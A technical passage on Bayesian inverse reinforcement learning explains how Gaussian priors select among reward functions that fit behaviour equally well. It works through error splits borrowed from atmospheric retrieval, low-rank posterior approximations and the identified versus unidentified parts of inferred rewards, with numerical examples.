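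An estimate along an unidentified direction can move when new reports arrive, which makes the data look informative about that direction. In the three-outcome example, the level stays at exactly 0 because the prior treats the outcomes alike, so the level is uncorrelated with the differences. Suppose instead that A has a prior variance of 4 while B and C keep a variance of 1, and that enough reports have arrived to establish that A is 2 above both B and C. The MAP estimates are then 1.78, −0.22 and −0.22, with an average of 0.44. The prior penalises A less than B or C for being far from zero, so all three estimates are higher than they would be with equal variances.

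### Why an independent prior is not neutral

In a decision process, the obvious prior gives each state and action an independent Gaussian reward with mean 0 and the same variance. Although this prior treats all states and actions alike, it favours some reward functions over others that fit the data equally well. Reward functions that differ only by potential shaping predict the same behaviour, so within such a family the posterior is highest where the prior is highest, which is at the reward function with the smallest sum of squares.

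Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that every family has exactly one smallest member. By analogy with physics, they treat potential shaping as the gradient of a function on a network of states and define a matching "divergence". The smallest reward function is the one with zero divergence, where for each state the total reward on transitions out equals γ times the total reward on transitions in. They wanted a standard representative of each family for purposes such as measuring the distance between two reward functions. Under an independent Gaussian prior, the same representative becomes the most probable account of what the person wants.

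The earlier example of the person who usually moves from X to Y and stays there illustrates this. The table gives the MAP estimates under two independent priors with mean 0, assuming the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly.

| Prior variances | Stay in X | Move from X to Y | Stay in Y | Move from Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every reward | −0.52 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| 1 for staying, 100 for moving | −0.41 | 2.17 | 0.41 | −2.17 |

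Under the first prior, the person likes staying in Y, dislikes staying in X and hardly cares about the moves. Under the second, the person mainly enjoys going to Y and hates going back. Both rewards predict the observed choices perfectly. Jenner and colleagues likewise found that they could not define the smallest reward function without first choosing a weight for each transition. In the Bayesian version, those weights are the prior precisions.

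A prior that was completely flat along the shaping directions would give equal density to reward functions that differ only by shaping. But it could not integrate to 1 over an unlimited range, so it would not be a probability distribution, and the posterior would have no single peak.

### Gaussian priors in the history of IRL

IRL researchers began using priors in this way around 2011. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2011) first considers an expert who never makes mistakes. The likelihood is 1 if the reward makes every observed action optimal and 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore the Gaussian prior restricted to rewards consistent with the observed actions, and the MAP estimate is the consistent reward nearest to the prior mean, in the distance defined by the prior precision. Because the consistency conditions are linear in the reward, finding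 it is a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently.

The prior almost entirely determines the estimate in this method. If the observed policy is already optimal under the prior mean, the data leave the estimate at the prior mean. A prior mean of zero can also leave the method without an estimate. Qiao and Beling require the expert's actions to be strictly better than the alternatives, which rules out the zero reward but allows rewards arbitrarily close to it. Unless their limits on the reward exclude that region, no allowed reward is closest to zero.

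For incomplete or noisy observations, they used a Gaussian process, which is a Gaussian prior over functions. A kernel function gives the prior covariance between the rewards of any two states, usually so that similar states have similar rewards. In simulated grids, this version reached the teacher's goal more often than Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with few observations.

One of Qiao and Beling's results illustrates how the prior selects among equivalent rewards. Given the complete policy, every algorithm found a reward that led to exactly that policy. Yet on a 30 × 30 grid, a reinforcement learner needed 75 seconds to find the policy from the linear method's reward, 64 seconds from the quadratic program's and 35 seconds from the Gaussian process's. Qiao and Beling suspected that their methods "tend to shape reward", giving the learner extra guidance. That would be useful for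 training a robot, but it isn't evidence of which reward the teacher had.

Also in 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined a Gaussian process with the maximum entropy model of an imperfect expert. Their algorithm learns the rewards together with a kernel weight for each feature of a state. A feature with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the reward. In a grid world with coloured objects, some of them irrelevant, 16 example paths were enough to learn rewards that produced policies as good as those from the true reward. In a driving simulator with discrete features, the method did only slightly better than its rivals on the training roads, but much better on new ones. There were no demonstrations on the new roads, so the predicted rewards there depended on the kernel's assumption about which situations are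 alike. That assumption worked well in these tests, which Levine and colleagues chose to be hard for linear methods.

In the same year, Choi and Kim showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several older algorithms compute MAP estimates, though they had not been described that way. They set the likelihood proportional to exp(β × fit), using each algorithm's own measure of fit, and treated any preference the algorithm had among rewards as the prior.

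| Earlier algorithm | Measure of fit | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | How far the expert's return falls short of the best possible | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same shortfall, or its square | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | The smallest difference, over all features, between an optimal policy's total and the expert's | Uniform |
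| Policy matching | Squared difference between predicted and observed policies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Log probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

A uniform prior over a fixed range makes the MAP estimate a maximum likelihood estimate within that range. The prior does not break ties between rewards that fit equally well, so the choice between them depends on something else, such as a restriction to a few features or the search's starting point.

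Choi and Kim also measured the effect of the prior by comparing a uniform prior with a Gaussian one, keeping the likelihood fixed. The Gaussian was the same distribution from which they drew the true reward weights. In their smallest grid problem, with 36 weights, the Gaussian prior cut the error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83. But the resulting policy was no better, falling 0.16 short of the optimal return, compared with 0.13 under the uniform prior. In the largest problem, with 1,024 weights, the Gaussian prior cut the error from 18.21 to 3.17 and the shortfall from 2.17 to 0.87.

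In the smallest problem, ignoring the data and guessing zero for every weight would have given an error of about 1.9, less than half the error under the uniform prior. Much of the Gaussian prior's advantage therefore came from keeping the weights small where behaviour revealed little about them. The prior was also exactly right, which helped, but an analyst studying a real person cannot ensure that.

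Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) later varied the prior itself. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, they extended the quadratic program to two opponents and tested it on a simple soccer game, with an observer who knew both players' complete strategies. Under the weakest priors, an agent that played by the inferred rewards had no chance of winning, while under the strongest it played about as well as one that knew the true rewards. The prior's covariances mattered more than its means.

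Gaussian priors remain common, partly because they are convenient. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, the posterior under a Gaussian prior stays fairly close to Gaussian, which supports their use of a Gaussian approximation.

### Choosing the scale of the prior

The prior variance τ² sets how strongly the estimates shrink, but analysts often have little idea what it should be. One solution, called empirical Bayes, is to choose the value that maximises the marginal likelihood p(y | τ²), which is the probability of the data averaged over all possible rewards. Qiao and Beling set their kernel parameters this way, using an approximation to the average.

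In the three-outcome example, the average of the nine comparisons has variance 2τ² + 1/9 before the observer sees it, and the lottery report has variance 1.5τ² + 1. The observed values of 2 and 1 are most probable when τ² is about 1.3. Using this value for the prior variance instead of 1 changes the estimated rewards only slightly, to 1.18, −0.74 and −0.44.

However, two numbers provide very little evidence about a variance. With τ² = 0.5 or τ² = 5, the observed values are still more than half as probable as with the best-fitting τ². A bigger problem is that the marginal likelihood depends only on the two differences, not on the level of the rewards. The chosen variance applies to the level only because the prior assumes the same variance everywhere. If the level had its own variance, changing that variance would not affect the marginal likelihood.

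It is important to average over the rewards rather than fit them together with the scale, because a joint fit can improve forever by narrowing the prior and setting every reward to zero. This happens because the prior density at all-zero rewards grows without limit as τ² approaches zero. Levine and colleagues, who fit the rewards and the kernel together, encountered this problem and added a further prior on the kernel's parameters to prevent it.

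Critics of empirical Bayes object that it uses the data both to choose the prior, which should not depend on the data, and to update it. Treating the chosen τ² as if it were known in advance also makes the final uncertainty too small.

A fully Bayesian analysis avoids the objection by giving τ² its own prior, called a hyperprior, and averaging over the values that remain plausible:

p(r | y) = ∫ p(r | y, τ²) p(τ² | y) dτ².

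Here p(τ² | y) is proportional to the marginal likelihood times the hyperprior, so the data enter only once. Empirical Bayes replaces the average over τ² with its single best value. This approximation is good when many well-measured directions share the same scale, because the marginal likelihood then has a sharp peak. It is poor with only two measured differences, because it discards values of τ² that fit the reports almost as well. Bakeer and colleagues describe both approaches for their bridge, where many measurements inform a single smoothness parameter.

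For unidentified directions, the hyperprior only replaces an assumed variance with an assumed distribution over variances. If the overall level of the rewards has its own variance, independent of the others, the posterior for that variance equals its hyperprior, however many comparisons the person makes.

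## Splitting the posterior covariance when everything is linear and Gaussian

With a Gaussian prior, an observer gets one estimate of the reward and a posterior covariance matrix that describes how far off the estimate may be. When the reports depend linearly on the rewards and all errors are Gaussian, this matrix is exactly the sum of a part due to the prior and a part due to noise in the data.

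The formula comes from atmospheric science, but the algebra is the same when the unknowns are rewards. Atmospheric researchers use satellite measurements of radiation to infer conditions at each height in the air. The measurements cannot resolve fine vertical detail, so the researchers fill the gaps with prior information and then have to estimate how much error this causes. *Atmospheric Remote Sensing* (Rodgers, 2001), a lecture course at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, covers both the Bayesian approach and the analysis of these errors. *A retrieval strategy for interactive ensemble data assimilation* (Hoffman, 2018) collects the main equations from Rodgers's 2000 textbook.

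### How the estimate depends on the true reward

As before, y = Gr + e, where e is the list of errors, and the prior is N(m, Σ₀). Let N be the covariance matrix of the errors, which is σ² times the identity matrix I when they are independent with variance σ². The posterior covariance is

Σ = (GᵀN⁻¹G + Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹,

and the estimated reward is

r̂ = m + K(y − Gm), with K = ΣGᵀN⁻¹.

Each entry of the gain matrix K is the change in one estimated reward when one report rises by 1. (Atmospheric scientists often swap the letters G and K.) In the example with three outcomes and ten reports, each comparison of A with B has a gain of 0.053 for A, −0.053 for B and 0 for C. The lottery report has gains of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4. The nine comparisons add up to 18 and the lottery report is 1, so the estimate for A is 18 × 0.053 + 0.2, or about 1.15, as before.

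Replacing y by Gr + e gives

r̂ = Rr + (I − R)m + Ke, with R = KG.

R is the resolution matrix, which atmospheric scientists call the averaging kernel and write as A. The estimate is therefore the sum of a blurred version of the true reward, a contribution from the prior mean, and noise. The table shows R for the example.

| | Weight on true r(A) | Weight on true r(B) | Weight on true r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
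| Estimate of r(A) | 0.57 | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Estimate of r(B) | −0.37 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| Estimate of r(C) | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

With perfect data, the table would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Here every row sums to 0 because no report depends on the overall level of the rewards.

Vergely, Valette and colleagues (2010), in *Spatial distribution of interstellar dust in the Sun vicinity*, used the same kind of matrix to check a map of nearby dust based on the light of about 6,000 stars. They trace the idea to Backus and Gilbert (1970). Where the entries in a row sum to nearly zero, the map stays close to the prior whatever the true density, so they marked every place where the sum was below 0.5. They also set the prior density at about twice the average measured value, partly so that an empty region on the map would come from the star data.

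The row totals suit the dust map because each star's light reveals the total dust in front of it. They would be misleading for the three outcomes, because even after a million comparisons of A with B the totals would be zero, although the observer would know the difference between A and B almost perfectly.

The matrix also lets an analyst remove the prior mean from a finished estimate. Hoffman subtracts (I − R)m, which leaves only the blurred truth and the noise. In the earlier example with a prior mean of 5 for every reward, this lowers each estimate by 5 and gives the same estimates as a prior mean of zero. Two analysts who disagree only about the prior mean can therefore compare their results directly. The prior covariance still affects the result, because R depends on it.

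### Rodgers's identity

Subtracting the true reward from the estimate gives the error,

r̂ − r = −(I − R)(r − m) + Ke.

Under the model, r − m has covariance Σ₀, e has covariance N, and the two are independent. The covariance of the error is therefore

Σ = (I − R) Σ₀ (I − R)ᵀ + K N Kᵀ.

The two terms sum to the posterior covariance Σ. The definition of Σ implies I − R = ΣΣ₀⁻¹, so the first term is ΣΣ₀⁻¹Σ. The second term is ΣGᵀN⁻¹GΣ. Their sum is Σ(Σ₀⁻¹ + GᵀN⁻¹G)Σ = ΣΣ⁻¹Σ = Σ.

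The first term is the prior-driven part, which atmospheric scientists call smoothing error. It comes from pulling the estimate towards the prior mean when the true reward lies elsewhere. The second term is the data-driven part, which comes from noise in the reports. If the same person, with the same rewards, made all ten reports repeatedly, the estimates would scatter with covariance KNKᵀ. The mean of those estimates would usually differ from the true reward, and the prior-driven part is the average squared size of this bias over all the rewards that the prior allows.

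Along one direction with information ratio λ, the estimate is a weighted average of the value from the data, with weight λ/(1 + λ), and the prior mean, with weight 1/(1 + λ). With the prior variance scaled to 1, the prior-driven part of the posterior variance is the squared prior weight, 1/(1 + λ)². The value from the data has noise variance 1/λ, and multiplying this by the squared data weight gives the data-driven part, λ/(1 + λ)². The two parts add up to the posterior variance, 1/(1 + λ). The table gives the results for the example, with each combination scaled to have a prior variance of 1.

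| Combination of rewards | λ | Prior-driven part | Data-driven part | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 18 | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Average of A and B, minus C | 1.5 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| Average of all three | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Total | | 1.163 | 0.290 | 1.453 |

About 80% of the remaining variance is prior-driven, and most of that concerns the overall level of the rewards.

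The prior-driven share of the variance depends heavily on the quantity being estimated. The rewards r(A) and r(B) each have a posterior variance of 0.43, of which 85% is prior-driven. For the difference between them, only 5% of the variance is prior-driven and the other 95% is noise, because the prior-driven errors in the two rewards are almost identical and mostly cancel. An analyst who split the variance of each reward separately might wrongly conclude that the prior dominates the comparison.

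### Why a small data-driven part can mean good data or none

The data-driven part, λ/(1 + λ)², is zero when there are no data, rises to a maximum of ¼ at λ = 1, and then falls back towards zero. Suppose the reports comparing A with B have an error variance of 18 instead of 1. The prior variance of the difference is 2, so λ is one ninth of the number of reports. The variances below are again fractions of the prior variance.

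| Comparisons of A with B | λ | Prior-driven part | Data-driven part | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 81 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The data-driven part is 0.09 after one report and again after 81, although the posterior variance is nine times smaller after 81. With no reports, the estimate equals the prior mean and contains no noise. The first few reports increase the gain, which adds noise to the estimate. Later, averaging over many reports reduces the noise faster than the gain grows.

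The data-driven part is therefore a poor guide to how much more data would help. After one report, most of the uncertainty about the difference is prior-driven, but further comparisons would remove nearly all of it. The covariance split puts this uncertainty in the same term as uncertainty about the overall level, which comparisons cannot reduce.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic instead. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain in the next observation even if the reward were known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the reward itself, and both parts of the covariance split are of this kind.

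Suppose the observer in the original example wants to predict a tenth comparison of A with B. The prediction has a variance of 1.105. The random error in the new report contributes 1, which is aleatoric, and uncertainty about r(A) − r(B) contributes the other 0.105, which is epistemic. The covariance split divides only the 0.105. When people make choices instead of reports, the aleatoric part is the randomness of the choice, such as the 27% chance that a person with β = 1 picks an option whose reward is lower by 1.

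The data-driven part is easy to confuse with aleatoric uncertainty, which some researchers call "data uncertainty". Both come from random errors in reports, but the data-driven part comes from errors in past reports, which have already affected the estimate, while aleatoric uncertainty concerns the error in a future report. After 900 comparisons instead of nine, the data-driven variance of the difference would fall from about 0.1 to about 0.001, but the next report would still have an error variance of 1.

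### Counting what the data determine

Along each direction, the estimate gives the data a weight of λ/(1 + λ), and the data reduce the prior variance by that same fraction. In the example, these weights add up to 1.55, so the ten reports determine about one and a half of the three unknown quantities.

The total is also the trace of R, the sum of its diagonal entries. Batalha and Wogan (2026), in *Exoplanet Atmosphere Spectral Sensitivity Analysis with PICASO*, use the trace to compare designs for a space telescope before running more demanding analyses. They describe a diagonal entry near 1 as a sign that the data determine the corresponding parameter, and one near 0 as a sign that the prior does. The trace is the number of degrees of freedom to which the observation is sensitive.

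When the prior is correlated, the individual diagonal entries cannot always be read as fractions, because some can be negative. Suppose A and B have prior variances of 1 and a prior covariance of 0.9, and the only report gives r(A) − 2r(B) with an error variance of 1. The diagonal entries are then −0.33 for A and 0.92 for B. Their total, 0.58, is still correct, because it equals the data weight of the one combination the person reported.

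A data weight barely grows once a direction is well measured. With 900 comparisons of A with B instead of nine, the total of the weights would rise only from 1.55 to 1.60. Batalha and Wogan also calculate the information content, which is the sum of ½ log₂(1 + λ) over all directions and has no upper limit. With the same change, the information content would rise from 2.8 to 6.1 bits. The total weight is better for counting how many quantities the data determine, and the information content is better for comparing how precisely the data determine them.

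Along a single eigenvector, the data weight λ/(1 + λ) equals both the fraction of prior variance that the data removed and the fraction of the remaining variance that is data-driven, meaning that it comes from noise. These fractions need not match when variances are summed across directions. In the example, the data removed 52% of the total prior variance, but only 20% of the remaining variance is data-driven, because most of what remains lies along the direction that the data did not inform.

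It can also fail for a quantity that is correlated with others in the prior. Under the earlier prior, with a variance of 4 for A and 1 for B and C, learning the differences between the rewards exactly reduces the variance of the average of the three rewards from 0.67 to 0.44. No report depended on the average, but the data still remove a third of its variance because the prior correlates it with the differences. Rodgers's identity attributes all of the remaining 0.44 to the prior, since the differences are observed without noise.

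### Directions where the data outweigh the prior

Another way to summarise the posterior is to list the directions in which it differs much from the prior. Spantini, Solonen and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal low-rank approximations of Bayesian linear inverse problems*, did this to reduce the computation needed for problems with very many unknowns, such as X-ray tomography. They approximate the posterior covariance by changing the prior covariance along only a few directions. They proved that, for any fixed number of directions, the best ones are those with the highest information ratios, under a broad class of measures of how closely the approximation matches the true posterior.

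The chosen directions span the likelihood-informed subspace. *Likelihood-informed Model Reduction for Bayesian Inference of Static Structural Loads* (2025) describes them as the directions about which the data are most informative relative to the prior uncertainty. An information ratio above 1 means the data constrain a direction more than the prior does, so 1 is a natural cut-off. This cut-off keeps two of the three directions in the example.

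Other cut-offs are possible. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that a cut-off of 1 keeps directions whose variance at least halves, while a cut-off of 3 keeps those whose variance falls to a quarter or less. It suggests a cut-off as low as 0.01 for exploratory work. In the example, a cut-off of 3 would keep only the difference between A and B.

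The cut-off matters if the analyst then ignores the data along the directions it excludes. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) does this, using the posterior inside the subspace and the prior outside it. In the example with a cut-off of 3, this would raise the variance of the middle combination from 0.4 back to 1, and the total from 1.453 to 2.053. Accepting more variance in exchange for faster computation is reasonable when there are thousands of weakly informed directions, but with only three unknowns it discards a useful report.

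With a cut-off of zero, the subspace contains every direction that the data inform at all. *Data-informed posterior approximation for Bayesian linear inverse problems* (Li, 2026) characterises this set of directions and shows that its dimension equals the rank of G. The rank is two in the example, because the nine comparisons of A with B all repeat the same row. *Optimal low-rank approximations for linear Gaussian inverse problems on Hilbert spaces* (Carere and Lie, 2025) extends the theory to infinitely many unknowns and shows that finitely many observations still change the prior along only finitely many directions. For a Gaussian process prior over the rewards of a continuous range of states, ten linear reports could therefore inform at most ten directions, and the posterior variance would equal the prior variance along every other direction.

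Spantini and colleagues measure the reduction in variance relative to the prior, which can rank directions differently from the absolute reduction. Suppose an analyst believes two outcomes are nearly alike, so the prior variance of their difference is 0.01, and the data reduce it to 0.001. Along another direction, the data reduce the variance from 4 to 3.2. The absolute reduction is much larger in the second direction, but the relative reduction is 90% in the first and only 20% in the second. The relative measure does not depend on the units. It also gives a high rank to directions where the data are informative even though the prior was already narrow, which Spantini and colleagues note may be a sign of a poor prior.

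The three summaries respond differently to a change in the prior. The table shows their values in the example when every reward has a prior variance of 0.1, 1 or 10.

| Summary | Prior variance 0.1 | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-driven share of the posterior variance | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Sum of the data weights | 0.77 | 1.55 | 1.93 |
| Number of directions with λ above 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

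Widening the prior variance from 1 to 10 increases the influence of the reports on the estimate, so the sum of the data weights rises. The prior-driven share also rises, because the variance of the overall level grows tenfold and no report reduces it. An analyst who widens the prior to reduce its influence will get estimates of the differences that depend less on the prior, but a posterior whose total variance depends on it more. Narrowing the prior variance to 0.1 also increases the prior-driven share, because the estimate then stays so close to the prior mean that noise in the reports has little effect on it.

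An extremely narrow prior can hide uncertainty altogether. If an analyst assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the prior variance is zero in every direction that those features cannot represent. The prior covariance then has no inverse, but *Dimension and model reduction approaches for linear Bayesian inverse problems* (2025) and *Error bounds for approximate posteriors from likelihood-informed reduced-order models* (2026) extend the theory to this case. The motivating application is loads on structures, where uncertainty often doesn't affect every part of the system, so zero variance is a reasonable assumption. For a person's reward, zero variance may only reflect which features the analyst thought of. Rodgers's identity can still be calculated, using K = Σ₀Gᵀ(GΣ₀Gᵀ + N)⁻¹, but both of its terms are zero in the directions with no prior variance.

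### What the split takes for granted

The prior-driven part equals the actual average squared error only if the prior covariance matches how much rewards vary. If the level of people's rewards has a variance of 4 and the analyst assumes 1, the expected squared error in the level is 4, but the formula gives 1. *Determination of the best optimal estimation parameters* (2012) compares infrared soundings of the atmosphere with independent measurements and finds that errors are smallest when the prior covariance matches the actual spread of atmospheric states. Atmospheric scientists can estimate that spread from other instruments, but comparisons between outcomes can't be used to estimate the spread in the overall level of people's rewards.

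The data-driven part also requires the right noise covariance. *Determination of the best optimal estimation parameters* finds that underestimating the measurement error does more harm than overestimating it. For example, an analyst might have a single report about a reward, with a prior variance of 1 and a true error variance of 1. If they assume the right error variance, the expected squared error of the estimate is 0.5. If they assume 0.1, it rises to 0.83, and an overestimate would have to reach 10 to do as much harm. Assuming 0.1 also gives a reported posterior variance of 0.09, about a ninth of the true expected squared error.

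Von Clarmann (2014), in *Smoothing error pitfalls*, raises the more basic objection that smoothing error does not belong in an error budget, because it does not follow the usual rules for carrying Gaussian errors from one calculation to another. When an analyst describes the atmosphere at a limited number of heights, the smoothing error leaves out variation between those heights, and converting the result to a finer grid does not restore it. Von Clarmann describes the choice of a coarse grid as an indirect prior assumption that does not appear in the formal prior.

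The same problem can arise with rewards. Suppose outcome A covers two versions of a meal, and the person's reward for each version differs from the average of the two by an amount with variance 0.5. The posterior variance of 0.43 for A describes only the average. The variance for one version is 0.93 if the difference is independent of everything else in the model. The extra 0.5 is prior-driven, but it doesn't appear in the prior-driven part calculated for A, B and C. The algebra of the identity still holds under von Clarmann's objection, but the split applies only to the outcomes the analyst chose to list. A finer list needs its own prior covariance and calculation.

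The two-term formula also assumes that the observer knows G exactly. Rodgers's full error analysis adds a term for uncertain quantities that the analyst holds fixed in the model. In *Laboratory study of mineral dust optical properties* (2026), Alalam, Herbin and colleagues inferred how dust absorbs and refracts light, and most of their uncertainty came from one such quantity, the assumed sizes of the particles. Measurement noise contributed only about 1%. Their starting estimate was not a prior in the strict sense because it came from the same measurements as the final one, so they call it a regularisation state.

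In the example with three outcomes, the uncertain quantity might be the scale on which the person reports differences. If the scale could be wrong by 10%, an estimated difference of about 2 could be wrong by about 0.2. More reports from the same person would not reduce this error, and neither term of the two-part split includes it.

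## Identified and unidentified parts of a reward

The identification split divides uncertainty about the reward into the part that unlimited data of the same kind would remove and the part that would remain. It works for any choice model. Rodgers's identity also divides the uncertainty, but it requires reports that depend linearly on the reward, and choices don't depend on it linearly.

### The part of the prior that never changes

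Suppose that the data D depend on the reward function r only through some feature of it, φ. When a person reports differences between A, B and C, φ consists of the two independent differences. When an observer watches someone act, φ is the person's policy. Bayes' rule with φ held fixed gives

p(r | φ, D) = p(D | r, φ) × p(r | φ) / p(D | φ)

= p(r | φ).

The second line follows because D depends on r only through φ, so p(D | r, φ) equals p(D | φ) and the two cancel. Once φ is known, no dataset of this kind can add information about the reward.

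The statistician Dawid used this property in 1979 to define an unidentified parameter as one that is independent of the data given the other parameters (reviewed in *The Bayesian Way*, 2025). Econometricians use the same property to study partially identified models, in which the data narrow down a quantity without determining its exact value. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives a version of the definition that also covers unknown functions.

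Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, divide the prior accordingly. The prior on φ is revisable, because the data update it, while the prior on r given φ is unrevisable. The posterior is

p(r | D) = ∫ p(r | φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

and the data affect only p(φ | D). The law of total variance then gives the identification split:

Var(r | D) = E[ Var(r | φ) | D ] + Var( E[r | φ] | D ).

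The first term is the uncertainty about r that would remain if φ were known, averaged over the values of φ that are still plausible. The second is the uncertainty about φ, measured by how much the best guess of r varies across those values.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) illustrates both terms with a medical example. A survey tested the blood of 787 people for HIV, and 699 results were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. φ consists of the proportions of negative, positive and missing results in the population. The share of missing results that would have been positive is unidentified. Gustafson gives this share a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and its posterior is the same uniform distribution for any dataset.

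Under this prior, the posterior for HIV prevalence has a mean of 9.1% and a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. When the split is applied to Gustafson's posterior, about 69% of the variance comes from the unknown share and 31% from uncertainty about the three proportions. The unidentified term fell from 0.025 before the survey to about 0.0002 afterwards, although the prior on the unknown share had not changed, because the survey showed that few results were missing and the unknown share therefore mattered less.

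### A split for reward functions

The application to rewards below is a derivation, not a published result. It combines the identification split with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, by which the reward functions that lead to an entropy-regularised agent's policy π are exactly those of the form

r = g(π) + Lv.

Here g(π) is (1/β) log π(a|s), and L is the matrix that turns a function v of the state into v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]. If β and the transition probabilities are known, the policy is the identified part and v is the unidentified part.

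Let the prior on r be N(m, Σ₀). Substituting g(π) + Lv for r in the prior density gives the exponent

−½ (g(π) + Lv − m)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (g(π) + Lv − m).

Changing variables from r to π and v also multiplies the density by a factor that depends only on π. For a fixed policy, the exponent is quadratic in v, so v is Gaussian, and the coefficient of the quadratic term is its precision, LᵀΣ₀⁻¹L. The policy appears only in the linear and constant terms, so it affects the mean of v but not its covariance, (LᵀΣ₀⁻¹L)⁻¹. This inverse exists because, with γ below 1, Lv is zero only when v is zero.

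The covariance of r given π is therefore

U = L (LᵀΣ₀⁻¹L)⁻¹ Lᵀ,

and the split becomes

Var(r | D) = U + Var( E[r | π] | D ).

An analyst can calculate U before observing anything. It depends on the prior covariance, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not on what the person does or how long anyone watches.

The same U applies to an ordinary Boltzmann agent, which chooses according to Q*. Let v(s) be the highest Q* in state s. The action with the highest Q* is also the most probable one, so the Boltzmann formula gives

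Q*(s, a) − v(s) = (1/β) log [ π(a|s) / max over a′ of π(a′|s) ].

Since r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[v(s′)], the reward is again g(π) + Lv, with the right-hand side above as the new g(π). Any v is possible because the new g(π) has a maximum of zero in every state, so v satisfies the Bellman equation. U is unchanged because only g has changed and U does not contain g.

In the earlier example with two places, X and Y, the table shows how much variance unlimited observation would leave.

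| Prior variances | Reward for staying in either place | Reward for moving either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every reward | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 for staying, 100 for moving | 0.60 | 39.6 |

With equal prior variances, watching the person forever would remove 75% of the variance of the rewards for staying but only 25% for moving, because raising v(Y) by 1 changes the reward for staying in Y by 0.1 and the reward for moving there by 0.9. More generally, if the priors are independent and have equal variances, a fraction 1/|A| of the total prior variance remains however long the person is watched, where |A| is the number of actions. In a grid with four possible moves, this fraction is a quarter.

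If β is unknown but independent of the reward in the prior, U stays the same. The second term then no longer shrinks to zero, because the same policy implies different values of g(π) for different values of β.

The split is easy to compute from posterior samples. Let P = UΣ₀⁻¹. The best guess of the reward given the policy is

E[r | π] = m + (I − P)(r − m),

where r is any reward function that leads to π. An analyst can therefore apply this formula to each sampled reward function, without calculating its policy, and the covariance of the results is the second term of the split. The other component, P(r − m), has the distribution N(0, U) both before and after the data arrive. If its covariance in the samples differs much from U, the sampling has gone wrong.

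Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, noted that a proper prior on all the parameters always makes it possible to analyse an unidentified model, but with the drawback that some quantities have identical priors and posteriors. P(r − m) is one such quantity. A flat prior on v would not avoid this drawback because, by a result that *The Bayesian Way* cites, no amount of behaviour could then make the posterior proper.

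### Learning about what the data do not measure

Data can change the posterior for an unidentified feature if the prior links that feature to an identified one. This happened with the overall level of the rewards when the prior variances were unequal.

Suppose that x and y are two features of a reward, each with a prior variance of 1, and that their prior correlation is 0.8. The data concern only x and remove 90% of its variance. Under a Gaussian prior, y equals 0.8x plus an independent remainder with variance 0.36, apart from a constant. The variance of y therefore falls from 1 to

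0.36 + 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.424.

The 0.36 is unidentified, and the other 0.064 would disappear if the observer learned x exactly.

It is less clear whether the data or the prior should get credit for the reduction of 0.576, because the variance of y would still be 1 if either the data or the correlation were missing. Any percentage split would be arbitrary. It is more informative to say that the data supplied the value of x and the prior supplied the rule for converting x into y. That rule is part of the unrevisable prior, so no data about x can test it.

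If the rule is mistaken and x and y are in fact uncorrelated, the expected squared error in the estimate of y is 1.58, while the reported variance is 0.42. Without the data, the expected squared error would have been 1. But the correlation of 0.8 might come from a study that measured both x and y in many similar people. The reduction in variance would then rest on evidence from other people.

Florens and Simoni analyse a similar case, in which the unidentified quantity is the mean of the prior on an identified one. For example, let b be how much more one person likes A than B, and let μ be the average of b over a population. Suppose μ has a prior variance of 1, and b has a variance of 1 given μ. Observing unlimited choices by this person would reveal b exactly but only reduce the variance of μ to ½. Florens and Simoni prove that, in general, the posterior mean of an unidentified quantity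 converges to its prior mean conditional on the identified part. The limit therefore comes from the prior, although the data determine which conditional mean applies.

Bounds on the rewards also cause indirect learning. Suppose that the rewards of A and B have independent uniform priors between −1 and 1, and that the person's choices reveal the difference exactly. If the difference is 0, the average of the two rewards could be anywhere between −1 and 1, with a variance of 0.33. If A's reward is higher by 1.9, then r(A) must be between 0.9 and 1, and the variance of the average is only 0.0008. The choices give information about the average only because the prior assumes that every reward is between −1 and 1. The unidentified term also depends on the data here, unlike under a Gaussian prior.

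The prior is often meant to allow indirect learning, as when Levine and colleagues' algorithm predicted rewards on new roads. The identification split shows how much uncertainty would remain after such extrapolation, but only if the prior correlations are right.

### States that nobody has observed

The second term of the split covers all uncertainty about the policy, not just noise in the data. This includes uncertainty about what the person would do in situations that never came up. Cao and colleagues assume that every state appears infinitely often in the record, which lets an observer estimate the whole policy from observed frequencies, but a real record can leave many states out.

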